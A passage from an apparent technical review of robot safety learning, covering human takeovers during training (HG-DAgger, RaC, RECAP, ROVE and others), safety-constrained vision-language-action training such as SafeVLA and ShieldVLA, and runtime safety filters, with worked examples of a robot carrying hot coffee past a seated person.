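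This met the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. CPL, trained on the same safety comparisons, met it on four, and CDT, which received the true cost of every step, met it on five. Haroon and Fleming did not test PreSa, and a script supplied all their comparisons, so the result is evidence against using CPL to learn safety from comparisons alone, but not against every direct method.

Choosing whole runs mattered more than having an accurate model. When the researchers used the model to weight individual steps, even the exact cost of each step didn't help. They explain this with a simple corridor in which the robot takes a safe or a risky action at every step. Suppose 20% of the recorded runs are entirely safe and the robot acts safely 70% of the time in the rest, so that 76% of all recorded actions are safe. If training gives safe actions 20 times the weight of risky ones, the clone acts safely 98.4%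 of the time. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a risky action is then about 1 in 6 million, whereas a clone trained only on the entirely safe runs never takes one.

### When direct learning should win

The experiments don't show whether direct learning is better in general, because the two-stage method compared with PreSa relied on CDT, which often exceeds its cost limits even when given the true costs. A fairer test would include PbCRL, a two-stage method from Li and colleagues that corrects its cost model with new labels during policy training.

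The theory is clearer, but it covers only single responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares two-stage RLHF with DPO. With unlimited data, the two methods reach the same policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the best policy. If only the policy network is too limited, two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as two-stage RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of these methods, also concludes that the better choice depends on the models and the data.

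Two-stage learning can also be more accurate when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model trained to rely on only a few features can achieve about (k log d)/n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are 1,000/n and about 35/n, ignoring constants. A rule about the cup might depend mainly on distance, speed and tilt, so a cost model could plausibly learn it from fewer labels than a policy would need. Nobody has yet shown this for long control tasks.

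### Working without a cost model

An engineer can use a cost model to find which moment of a run looks dangerous, then check whether people agree. PreSa can also score a clip, but the score measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference to act that way. Because the policy also learns from task preferences, a high score may mean the clip is safe, efficient, or both.

A cost model can also be reused to train a new policy, as Chirra and colleagues did for a different robot. A PreSa policy issues commands for one particular body, so a new robot would need new training, and probably new recordings. Changing the limit is also harder in PreSa, because the limit is built into the labels and someone has to label the clips again. In a two-stage method, the engineer can change the budget and retrain the policy with the same cost model.

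Selected data can be reused in a similar way. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on their certified runs for four tasks, and all 36 resulting policies stayed within the cost budget. On CarGoal1, CDT's cost fell from 37 to 7 against a budget of 25, but its reward also fell from 26 to 7.5.

A team that prefers direct learning could still train a cost model and use it only to look for dangerous runs. The policy would never be optimised against this model, so it would have less opportunity to exploit the model's errors. The team should train the cost model on labels that were not used to train the policy. Otherwise, the same labelling mistake could make the policy dangerous and cause the cost model to miss the danger.

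## What do robots learn when people step in during a run?

When a person takes over from a robot during a run, the robot mainly learns how to recover from its own mistakes, which recordings of people doing the task well rarely show. Two systems from 2025, RaC and RECAP, used takeovers to make robots much more reliable at jobs such as hanging shirts and assembling boxes. Their main results are about success and speed rather than harm. Takeovers are also messy data, because people step in late, fumble the handover, and correct the same mistake in different ways.

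### From labelling every step to taking over

DAgger, the 2010 algorithm that trains a policy on the states it visits itself, works in rounds:

1. An expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
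4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

The collection gradually comes to cover the situations the policy gets into, which is why the error bound improves. Ross and colleagues also let the expert choose some actions in early rounds, when the policy is still poor. If the expert's share halves each round, for instance, the expert chooses all the actions in the first round and a quarter in the third.

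Labelling every decision demands a lot of the expert. The cup robot makes 1,000 decisions per trip, so ten trips need 10,000 labels. The expert's labels also have no effect on the robot's movements while it is in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, point out that people steer badly under these conditions, reacting late and then over-correcting. In the kitchen, the expert would also have to keep labelling while the robot's elbow drifted into someone's shoulder.

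HG-DAgger (2019), short for "human-gated DAgger", lets the person watching the robot decide when to step in. They take full control when they don't like what it is doing, and hand control back afterwards. HG-DAgger adds only the stretches under human control to the training data.

Learning only from the person's corrections ignores the information in when they chose to step in. Suppose the robot's elbow starts to drift at step 550, the person takes over at step 600, and the robot resumes at step 750. HG-DAgger learns from steps 600 to 750. Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) also treats the robot's actions just before the takeover as bad and the rest of its actions as good enough. The policy then learns to copy the person's corrections and to stay in situations where nobody feels the need to step in. On a driving task, EIL learned to avoid collisions from about one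 minute of human control.

The weakness of EIL is that it also counts whatever the person fails to notice as "good enough", such as a near-miss that happens while they glance at their phone.

All three methods are now history as complete systems, although HG-DAgger survives as a standard baseline and as a way of collecting data.

### What clean demonstrations leave out

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, looked for two kinds of behaviour in a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. In a *recovery*, the robot gets out of trouble by returning to a state like those earlier in the task, while in a *correction* it does so by moving the task forward. Only 3.68% of the sampled episodes contained a recovery, and 16.58% contained a correction.

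This is to be expected from skilled demonstrators, because someone who carries the cup well never shows what to do when the elbow is 8 cm from a shoulder. Demonstrators could stage such moments, but Hu and colleagues argue that staged mistakes may not resemble the ones a particular policy makes. When a person takes over during a run, they start from a mistake the current policy actually made.

### RaC: rewind, then correct

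RaC, published in September 2025, requires a person who takes over to move the robot back to a familiar position and then complete the current stage of the task. The run ends as soon as they finish.

Rewinding helps because it is usually easier to learn than the task itself. For example, a shirt can lie on a table in many acceptable ways, but a hanger has to enter its collar in a fairly precise way. Once the robot is back in a familiar position, it can use what it already knows. Under HG-DAgger, people tend to continue the task from wherever the robot got stuck, so the policy has to learn a new manoeuvre for each unfamiliar position. The software shows people where to return the robot by overlaying the camera view with a heat map of where the grippers spent their time in the demonstrations.

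The run ends after the takeover because later stages would otherwise start from situations the person set up. In a simulated assembly task, ending the run early gave better results for the same amount of data.

Hu and colleagues used a two-armed robot to test RaC on three real-world tasks: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container, and packing a burger into a takeaway box. They began training with ordinary demonstrations, then added rounds of human takeovers. The policy then learned by imitation from the demonstrations, the human-controlled stretches, and any runs that succeeded without help.

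With five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% after about 89 hours of demonstrations, and another, GR-3, reached about 64% after 116 hours. These systems used different robots and models, so the takeovers don't account for all of the reduction in data. In a comparison on their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC needed at most half as much data as an approach that collected more full demonstrations. RaC also outperformed HG-DAgger.

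The trained policies succeeded more often in the rounds where they also made more recovery attempts. If each attempt works 60% of the time and the robot can always back out, allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to about 94%. But each attempt also exposes people to the robot again. If every attempt carries a 1% chance of hitting someone, allowing up to three raises the risk per task to about 1.6%. Rewinding also can't reverse some mistakes, such as spilling coffee, so RaC suits mistakes that the robot can undo.

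Success rates can also hide rough behaviour. In the simulated task, one robot trained only on full demonstrations kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in, and the trial counted as a success.

### RECAP: learning from the robot's own runs as well

RaC discards the robot's own actions from any run where someone stepped in. RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, also learns from those actions, including the mistakes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues introduced RECAP in *π\*0.6* (November 2025) and presented it at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026. They used it to train π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model and a predecessor of π0.7.

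In each round, the robot attempts the task many times, on its own or with an expert who can take over, and people label each run a success or a failure. A *value function* then learns to predict how the rest of a run will go. Finally, the policy learns from all the data, with each action marked as better or worse than expected.

The reward at step t of a run that ends at step T is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the run succeeds}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the run fails}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

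where C_fail is a large number. In a run that succeeds, the total from any point onwards is therefore minus the number of steps remaining, which is what the value function V learns to predict. The *advantage* of an action compares what happened over the next N steps with that prediction:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose V predicts 400 more steps. If V predicts 330 more after the next 50 steps, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction, and the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20. If the robot fumbles during those 50 steps and V then predicts 420 more, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

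During training, the model's prompt includes the text "Advantage: positive" for actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" for the others. This teaches the policy what both good and bad actions look like. At run time, the prompt always includes "Advantage: positive" to elicit good actions.

Human corrections skip this test and are always marked positive. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act optimally and that a takeover can disrupt the run. They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not have tried.

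#### The results

The tasks were making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Each takes 5 to 15 minutes, or 15,000 to 45,000 steps at 50 steps a second. On the hardest tasks, folding diverse laundry and making espresso, training on data from the robot's own runs and human corrections roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except diverse laundry.

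For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous trials and 360 trials with interventions. By the end, the robot folded and labelled the box within ten minutes in about 90% of trials.

Corrections were not always necessary. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 autonomous trials each, it succeeded 97% of the time without human corrections, though people still had to judge the outcomes. Amin and colleagues found that whether corrections or autonomous runs helped more depended on the task, and that using both generally worked best.

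#### Reliability is not safety

RECAP's reward penalises time and task failure but has no term for harm. Any reward that favours speed would score the cup robot higher for crossing the person's lap than for going around the chair, so RECAP could mark the actions that cross the lap as positive. Brushing the person's shoulder on the way would not change the reward unless it slowed the robot down.

Safety can affect training indirectly in two ways. The people who label the runs could count a dangerous run as a failure, and in box assembly their criteria did include damage to the box. An expert could also take over whenever the arm approached the lap and steer around it, and that correction would be marked positive even though it was slower. However, fast movements over the lap during autonomous runs could also be marked positive, and the policy would then learn both routes.

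RECAP's results are evidence of reliability, but not necessarily of safety. In box assembly, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so fewer failures might not mean fewer accidents.

### When people step in late

An elbow drifting at 0.25 metres a second covers 12.5 cm in half a second. If the person notices the drift when the elbow is 20 cm from the shoulder but takes control half a second later, the gap is already down to 7.5 cm. The correction teaches the robot how to pull away from 7.5 cm, but not how to avoid the drift.

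In one experiment in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) used HG-DAgger to train simulated humanoids separately on early, average and late corrections, with the same amount of each. They used a script to time the interventions. The humanoid trained on late corrections had a termination rate about three times as high as the one trained on early corrections.

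The people who supervised simulated cars also tended to react late, sometimes because they missed the problem and sometimes because they waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

Delayed takeovers are especially harmful to EIL, which treats driving as good until shortly before a takeover. When that happens, the driving it treats as good includes the original error. Treating a longer stretch before the takeover as bad doesn't solve the problem, because much of that driving may have been fine.

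Zhu and colleagues instead asked supervisors how late each takeover had been, on a scale of four levels:

1. The car had made only a minor mistake.
2. It had made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to crash.
4. It had crashed, or a crash was unavoidable.

The levels allow fair comparisons between clips. If a supervisor who tolerated level 2 mistakes stepped in, the clip must have been worse than any clip that the same supervisor or a stricter one let pass. A clip that a more tolerant supervisor let pass might have been just as bad, so the method doesn't compare the two clips. It learns a cost from the valid comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy then learns to copy the corrections and to keep this cost low everywhere else.

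The table shows how often the trained cars crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Comparisons of clips | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 34% | 24% | 40% |

The gain was large on the highway, where the team had collected more than 2,200 interventions, and small at the intersection. It also depended on honest answers about the delay. With rougher labels, the highway figure rose from 34% to 58%. Still, these figures measure something close to harm, which makes them more relevant to safety than a success rate.

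### When the takeover itself is clumsy

Taking over a humanoid with dexterous hands is harder than taking over a robot arm with a joystick, and training the robot to copy the operator's movements can make it worse. In *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics company XPENG and several universities, the software pauses the robot when a supervisor sees a failure coming. An operator in a motion-capture system then tries to match the robot's pose with their own body before control switches to them. Even skilled operators often hesitate, pull a hand back, or spend a while adjusting.

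A policy trained with HG-DAgger copied this hesitation. On both test tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, it did worse than the policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

ROVE splits each takeover run into the robot's autonomous control, the operator's adjustment, and the recovery. As in RECAP, each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1, but the end of the adjustment carries a penalty of 500. This lowers the value of everything up to that point, including the operator's fumbling, without lowering the value of the recovery. ROVE also evaluates corrections before marking them as positive, instead of doing so automatically.

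Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. The placement of the penalty seemed to matter, since moving it to the start of the takeover reduced whiteboard success from 65% to 50% in an otherwise identical setup. But with 20 trials per policy, the difference is only three successes.

The value function in ROVE is deliberately optimistic. Training gives more weight to outcomes that are better than predicted than to those that are worse, which keeps several clumsy recoveries from obscuring a skilful one. This could be unsafe, because an optimistic value function doesn't separate skill from luck. In the fast pass, the arm missed the person only because they happened to lean back. After a few escapes like that, the value function could rate the approach highly.

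The pause before the operator takes over is also a problem. A humanoid holding hot coffee over someone's lap, for example, would have to keep it there until the operator was in position.

### When corrections agree only in some directions

Different people, or the same person on different days, may lift the cup to about the same height but steer around the chair at different distances. A robot that copied every part of each correction equally would give the arbitrary distances as much weight as the consistent height.

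Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured this on a robot that plugs in a phone charger. Across the seven joints of the arm, the spread of human corrections differed by a factor of about three. Their method keeps a VLA fixed and trains a small extra policy to adjust its proposed actions. A separate model predicts how a person would correct each proposal. It gives an expected action â and a spread σ for each dimension of the action. The extra policy maximises reward while keeping the following quantity small:

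$$\rho=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

D is the number of dimensions. If people agree three times as closely on one joint as on another, the same deviation counts nine times as much on the first joint. A Lagrange multiplier sets how strongly ρ counts against the reward in each state.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other ways of improving the same VLA. RLT trains on human corrections without distinguishing between dimensions. DSRL uses no human takeovers and steers the VLA by choosing the random noise the model starts from. This DSRL is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name on which Gong and colleagues tested PreSa. The table gives success rates.

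| Task | Scored on | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | Critical phase | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Snack hanging | Whole task | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Cloth aligning | Critical phase | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Bowl placing (simulated) | Whole task | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

All methods had the same amount of robot data. RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging with about three times as much, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster. Two of the four tasks are scored only on the final precise movement, so the average only partly measures whole-task reliability.

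People's corrections can vary widely even in a direction that matters. Suppose half of them steer 20 cm to the left of a chair and half steer 20 cm to the right. A model with one average and one spread could predict a correction of zero with a spread of 20 cm, which would point the robot straight at the chair. The constraint would be weakest in the direction that matters, so the task reward would determine how the robot moves sideways. The experiments didn't test such a case.

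### A takeover as a preference

A robot can also treat a correction as a preference for the person's action over the one it was about to take. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers this way. In its example, a robot arm presses a bell, and people step in when the arm strays from a safe approach from above. Without the preference signal, the trained policy moves quickly to make contact and often slides sideways near the surface, where it could tip the bell over.

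For each takeover, the software stores the person's action a_p and the rejected action a_w. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to complete the task, and an extra loss pulls its action ã towards one and away from the other:

$$L=\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a-a_p\rVert-\lVert \tilde a-a_w\rVert\big)$$

The gate β(s) lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the preference counts in state s. Training pushes it towards 0 in states where the robot was driving by itself, since nobody expressed a preference there. In takeover states, its target is

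$$\beta_{\text{target}}=\sigma\big(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$$

where Q estimates the future reward after each action and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The person's advice therefore counts for less once the robot's own action looks as good.

However, "as good" refers to the task. The robot earns 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, so Q contains no information about danger. If a risky shortcut finishes sooner, the gate's target falls below one half, but not far. If we ignore a small bonus for varied behaviour, the two Q values can differ by at most about 1, so the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73.

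On three real tasks with a robot arm, Mo and colleagues report strong success rates, faster learning and much less human intervention than with earlier methods.

### Automating the takeover

Watching a robot for hours is tedious, so Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model, *UniIntervene*, to intervene in place of the human supervisor. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of a normal rate. When the total shortfall is large enough, the software finds a similar situation in a memory of past takeovers and steers the robot towards a good state reached after that takeover.

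They added this to HiL-SERL, an established system combining reinforcement learning with human takeovers. Average success over five real tasks rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The reduction in human labour is the clearer result, since the higher success rate means only seven more successes in 100 trials.

Stalled progress triggers a takeover, whether or not there is danger. In the fast pass, the arm keeps moving towards its goal, so nothing would trigger one. A robot that stops to let someone stand up makes no progress, so the software might push it to carry on. Deng and colleagues say that people are still needed for rare and unsafe failures. Systems that check each action for danger need a limit to enforce rather than a measure of progress.

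### When takeovers become rare

As a policy improves, a person has to watch the robot for longer to collect each correction. If the cup robot needs help on one trip in 20, the person watches for about seven minutes per correction. If it needs help on one trip in 1,000, they watch for more than five and a half hours. At that rate, collecting 360 corrections would take 2,000 hours.

The kind of corrections people make also changes. In RaC's simulated task, ordinary takeovers contained about one step of recovery for every three of correction at one stage of training, but only one for every ten at another. Recovery fell sharply in later rounds. When people had to rewind first, the ratio stayed between 1:1 and 1:2. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow too, because people who trust a robot give it longer to fix its own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report that BEE's estimate of human agreement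 is less reliable where corrections are sparse.

New corrections can also be outnumbered by old ones. If three rounds produce 300, 100 and 20 corrections, fewer than 5% of them concern the latest policy's mistakes, so simply pooling them all gives the last 20 little influence.

A falling takeover rate may therefore mean that the robot has improved or that its supervisor has become less attentive or more tolerant. With UniIntervene, the rate of human takeovers also falls because software does some of the supervisor's work.

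Engineers can get around the shortage by starting runs where trouble is likely. ROVE began some runs partway through a task, and RECAP's T-shirt test started every run from a position that the earlier policy handled badly. For the cup robot, a team could fill the cup with cold water and start each run with the arm already drifting towards a crash-test dummy. They could then collect corrections in an afternoon that would otherwise take months of watching.

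## How are safety limits enforced in training and in operation?

Engineers can build a safety limit into the policy during training, or add a safety filter that checks each action while the robot runs. Training makes unsafe actions less likely, but it can't stop one when the policy makes a mistake. A filter can override an unsafe action, but only if it can detect the danger. Both methods need something to identify unsafe situations, which in recent systems is usually a simulator, a geometric rule or a vision-language model, and only rarely a person.

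### A price on violations

Safe RLHF limits a chatbot's harm with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as an adjustable penalty weight. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, with a separate multiplier and limit for each kind of violation.

The team trained a simulated home robot to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, draws on 150,000 generated indoor scenes with five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that have left the robot's view, crowded fragile objects, things about to fall (such as a knife on a table edge), and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The simulator supplied the safety signal by counting each step that broke a rule. When a violation took several steps to unfold, the simulator counted only the last step, so the robot still had to learn what had caused the violation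 earlier.

The limit was set at a fifth of the safety cost reached by FLaRe, which trains the same kind of model for task success alone. This is a convenient choice, but nobody has judged a fifth of FLaRe's collisions to be acceptable.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% success, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
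| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's total cost was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was about three percentage points higher. On tasks that were nearly impossible to complete, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

The hazards in the training scenes mattered as much as the multiplier. When Zhang and colleagues trained on simple one-room scenes without hazards, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%. The learned caution also depended partly on how the scenes looked, as changing their colours raised the cost of picking up an object from 0.4 to 1.8. The team also deployed a policy on a real two-armed robot. They report that it avoided obstacles but give no violation rate.

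### Why one price is too blunt

A multiplier applies the same penalty to a violation in every situation. Suppose the cup robot receives a penalty of λ for each step within 10 cm of the seated person. In a cramped kitchen, the short path includes 45 such steps. The detour avoids them but loses 0.6 of the reward because it is slow. On another day, the person asks the robot to hand them the cup, which earns a reward of 1 and takes 80 steps within 10 cm.

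With λ = 0.01, the penalty for the short path is 0.45, which is less than the penalty for the detour, so the robot still passes close to the person. With λ = 0.014, the short path's penalty rises to 0.63 and the robot takes the detour. But the penalty for the handover is now 1.12, which exceeds its reward, so the robot does not give the person their coffee. No single value of λ produces both the detour and the handover, because the detour needs λ above 0.0133 and the handover needs it below 0.0125.

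The multiplier also reacts late. It rises only after recent runs have exceeded the budget and falls when they come in under it, so training can swing between risky and overly cautious policies. Even when the multiplier settles, the budget applies only to the average over runs, so individual runs can still exceed it.

Average cost does not measure how many runs include a violation. In a later paper, Tayal and Nambi count a run as a success only if it has no violations. By that standard, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation runs and 34% of fetching runs, although its average costs were close to those in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but many SafeVLA runs that succeed by the ordinary standard probably include a violation.

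### Reward in the safe set, recovery at its edge

Tayal and Nambi's own method, ShieldVLA, replaces the single price with a decision about each state. A *safety critic*, Q(o, a), estimates the worst safety margin the robot will face if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It is a learned version of the reachability calculation that defines the safe set. Training then depends on a threshold δ:

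- If Q is above δ, the update pursues the task reward and ignores safety.
- If Q is at or below δ, the update ignores the reward and changes the action to raise Q.

Suppose δ is 2 cm for the cup robot. A slow handover at 0.1 metres a second, 5 cm from the person, has a margin of 4.5 cm, so training does not correct it. An approach at 0.8 metres a second from 33 cm has a margin of 1 cm, so training teaches the robot to brake, however high the reward for the approach. The method still uses a multiplier, but only to set the strength of these recovery updates.

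The table compares the two methods on five simulated tasks, using the stricter definition of success.

| Task | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles | 22% success, cost 2.7 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Home navigation | 59%, 1.8 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Home fetching | 34%, 9.0 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi say that costs fell by 57% on average, but their figures give about 47% when each task counts equally. ShieldVLA did better on every task, though it still failed or broke a rule in at least 32% of runs.

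Separating reward from recovery seems mainly to reduce excess caution. On the wheeled robot, the team also tried using the same critic as a penalty in every state instead of as a threshold. Success was 33% and cost was 7.8 with the penalty, compared with 54% and 6.9 with the threshold.

### Practising in predicted video

Both methods learn from collisions, so they need a simulator in which collisions are harmless. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator during policy training with a world model that generates video of what the cameras would show after each action. The policy tries 16 sequences of actions from the same starting image. One network scores task progress from the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. A multiplier balances progress against contact risk.

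The cost of an attempt is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps, so short accidents count for more than they would in an average over all steps. An attempt with a five-step brush, where the contact probability is 1 on those steps and 0 elsewhere, has a cost of 5/16, or 0.31, compared with 0.005 if averaged over all 1,000 steps of the cup task. The limit of 0.2 applies to the average cost over the group, so if only one attempt in 16 contains the brush, the group's cost is 0.02 and the multiplier falls.

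The contact predictor learned from 1,500 simulated runs, half of which included collisions. The simulator labelled the contacts. Adapting the system to a real arm took 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and required no recordings of dangerous behaviour.

On SafeLIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, SafeDojo finished the task without a collision in 53% of runs, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. SafeDojo finished 64.5% of runs in total, so about one success in six involved a collision. When obstacles stood in new places, farther from the target but in the arm's path, both methods finished about 50% of runs without a collision. On five real-world tasks, 70% of SafeDojo's runs were both successful and safe, though the number of trials was modest. The labels record only whether contact happened, so a light touch and a hard blow are treated the same.

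### How a filter checks one action

A filter works on single actions, while the robot is running. For the cup robot, it can use the barrier function from earlier, h = d − v²/2, which is the gap left after the hardest stop that doesn't spill the coffee (1 metre per second squared). If h may shrink by at most 2% per step of 0.02 seconds, it can fall no faster than h per second. If a is the acceleration towards the person, negative when braking, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a), and the rule becomes

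$$a \le \frac{h}{v}-1$$

At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action. Suppose it wants to hold its speed of 0.8 metres a second, so a = 0.
2. The sensors report a distance of 60 cm, so h = 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28.
3. The rule allows accelerations up to 0.28/0.8 − 1 = −0.65.
4. The proposal is above that limit, so the filter replaces it with −0.65, the closest permitted value. If the policy had proposed braking at 0.8, the filter would have left it alone.
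5. The arm moves for 0.02 seconds, h drops to 0.274, and the process repeats.

The table shows what happens at other distances if the arm is moving at 0.8 metres a second and the policy outputs a command to hold that speed.

| Distance | h | Highest permitted a | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 cm | 0.88 | 0.10 | Nothing |
| 60 cm | 0.28 | −0.65 | Brakes at 0.65 |
| 34 cm | 0.02 | −0.98 | Brakes at 0.98 |
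| 25 cm | −0.07 | −1.09 | Cannot obey the rule without spilling |

The filter has to act before the arm reaches the state in the last row, which is outside the safe set. The chosen limit of 2% per step makes the filter start braking at 112 cm, although full braking could wait until 32 cm. A limit of 10% per step would delay the first correction to 48 cm and leave less room for error.

When the arm can move in several directions, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. When there is only one rule, Yang and colleagues calculate that action directly from a formula, so the check takes very little time.

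The calculation depends on accurate values of d and v. If the camera overestimates the distance to the person's shoulder by 5 cm, the filter can approve a stop in which the robot still touches the person.

### Filters for general-purpose robots

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety filter, AEGIS, to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. A separate vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. Depth cameras locate that object. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper, and applies a geometric rule to keep them apart. The correction takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step.

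Over 1,600 simulated runs, the share without a collision rose from 17% to 69%, and task success rose from 58% to 68%. Success improved because collisions had been knocking objects over, sometimes hiding the target.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both, but 31% of runs had a collision. In some, the vision-language model named the wrong object or the detector got its location wrong. The software also discards the outermost 20% of the depth points before fitting the ellipsoid, so part of the obstacle can stick out of it. The proof covers only the gripper, so it would not have applied to the elbow that brushed the seated person's shoulder.

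A filter can also move the robot into states that its policy handles badly. AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. This may help explain why a filter's results depend so much on the policy it is applied to. When *SafeDojo* reran AEGIS on a different model, the share of runs that finished safely fell from 39% without the filter to 28.5% with it.

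AEGIS chooses and locates its obstacle once, at the start, so the filter goes out of date if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the filter at every step. It uses the robot policy's internal attention to find the object the robot is reaching for, then treats everything else as an obstacle. If the attention signal is unclear, it treats the whole scene as obstacles.

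When obstacles moved during the run, collisions occurred in 76% of runs with no filter, 71% with a filter fixed at the start, and 27% with the updated filter. When obstacles were stationary, the fixed filter had collisions in fewer runs than the updated one (21% against 27%), but it used exact positions from the simulator. For the cup robot, a person leaning forward is a moving obstacle, so the updated filter looks like the right design. But the software takes 49 milliseconds a step, which is fast enough for a robot making 20 decisions a second but not 50. It also makes an emergency stop when it finds no safe action, which would spill the coffee.

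### Training with a filter, then removing it

A walking humanoid's estimates of its own position and surroundings are noisy, which makes a safety filter hard to rely on during operation. Yang and colleagues' method, CBF-RL, uses the filter in simulated training so that the robot can later run without one. The filter corrects each unsafe action before it takes effect. The reward penalises the policy for proposing an action that breaks the safety rule, and for the distance between the proposed and corrected actions.

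They tested the parts separately on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Success with a filter in operation | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalties only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalties | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. The filter had corrected the policy's bad proposals before they led to a collision, so nothing in training discouraged the policy from making them. A cup robot trained this way could learn to head for the person at full speed because the filter always braked for it.

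Adding penalties fixes most of this, but 7.3% of runs still failed without the filter, while 1% failed with it. Keeping the filter seems better where sensors are good enough. On a real humanoid, the policy trained with both the penalties and the filter steered around obstacles even when the operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high. Yang and colleagues don't give a failure rate for those trials. An engineer wrote the safety rule in each case, for example as the distance to the nearest cylinder.

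### Safety while the robot is still learning

Reinforcement learning can cause harm during training because the learner tries actions whose results it can't yet predict. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch the learner and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. They then used supervised learning to train a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, so that it could take over the blocking.

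Saunders and colleagues tested their method on Atari games with four hours of human oversight. When the catastrophes were simple, the method prevented all of them without slowing learning. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning kept causing catastrophes because their policies forgot what they had learned about dangers they no longer encountered. Saunders and colleagues also estimated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

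Dangerous actions are harder to block on a robot with momentum. If the cup robot is moving at 0.8 metres a second, a person who takes half a second to react would have to step in while it is still 72 cm away, when its approach looks harmless. A trained classifier reacts faster but can miss dangerous actions. If it misses 1% of them and the policy proposes 1,000 during training, about ten get through.

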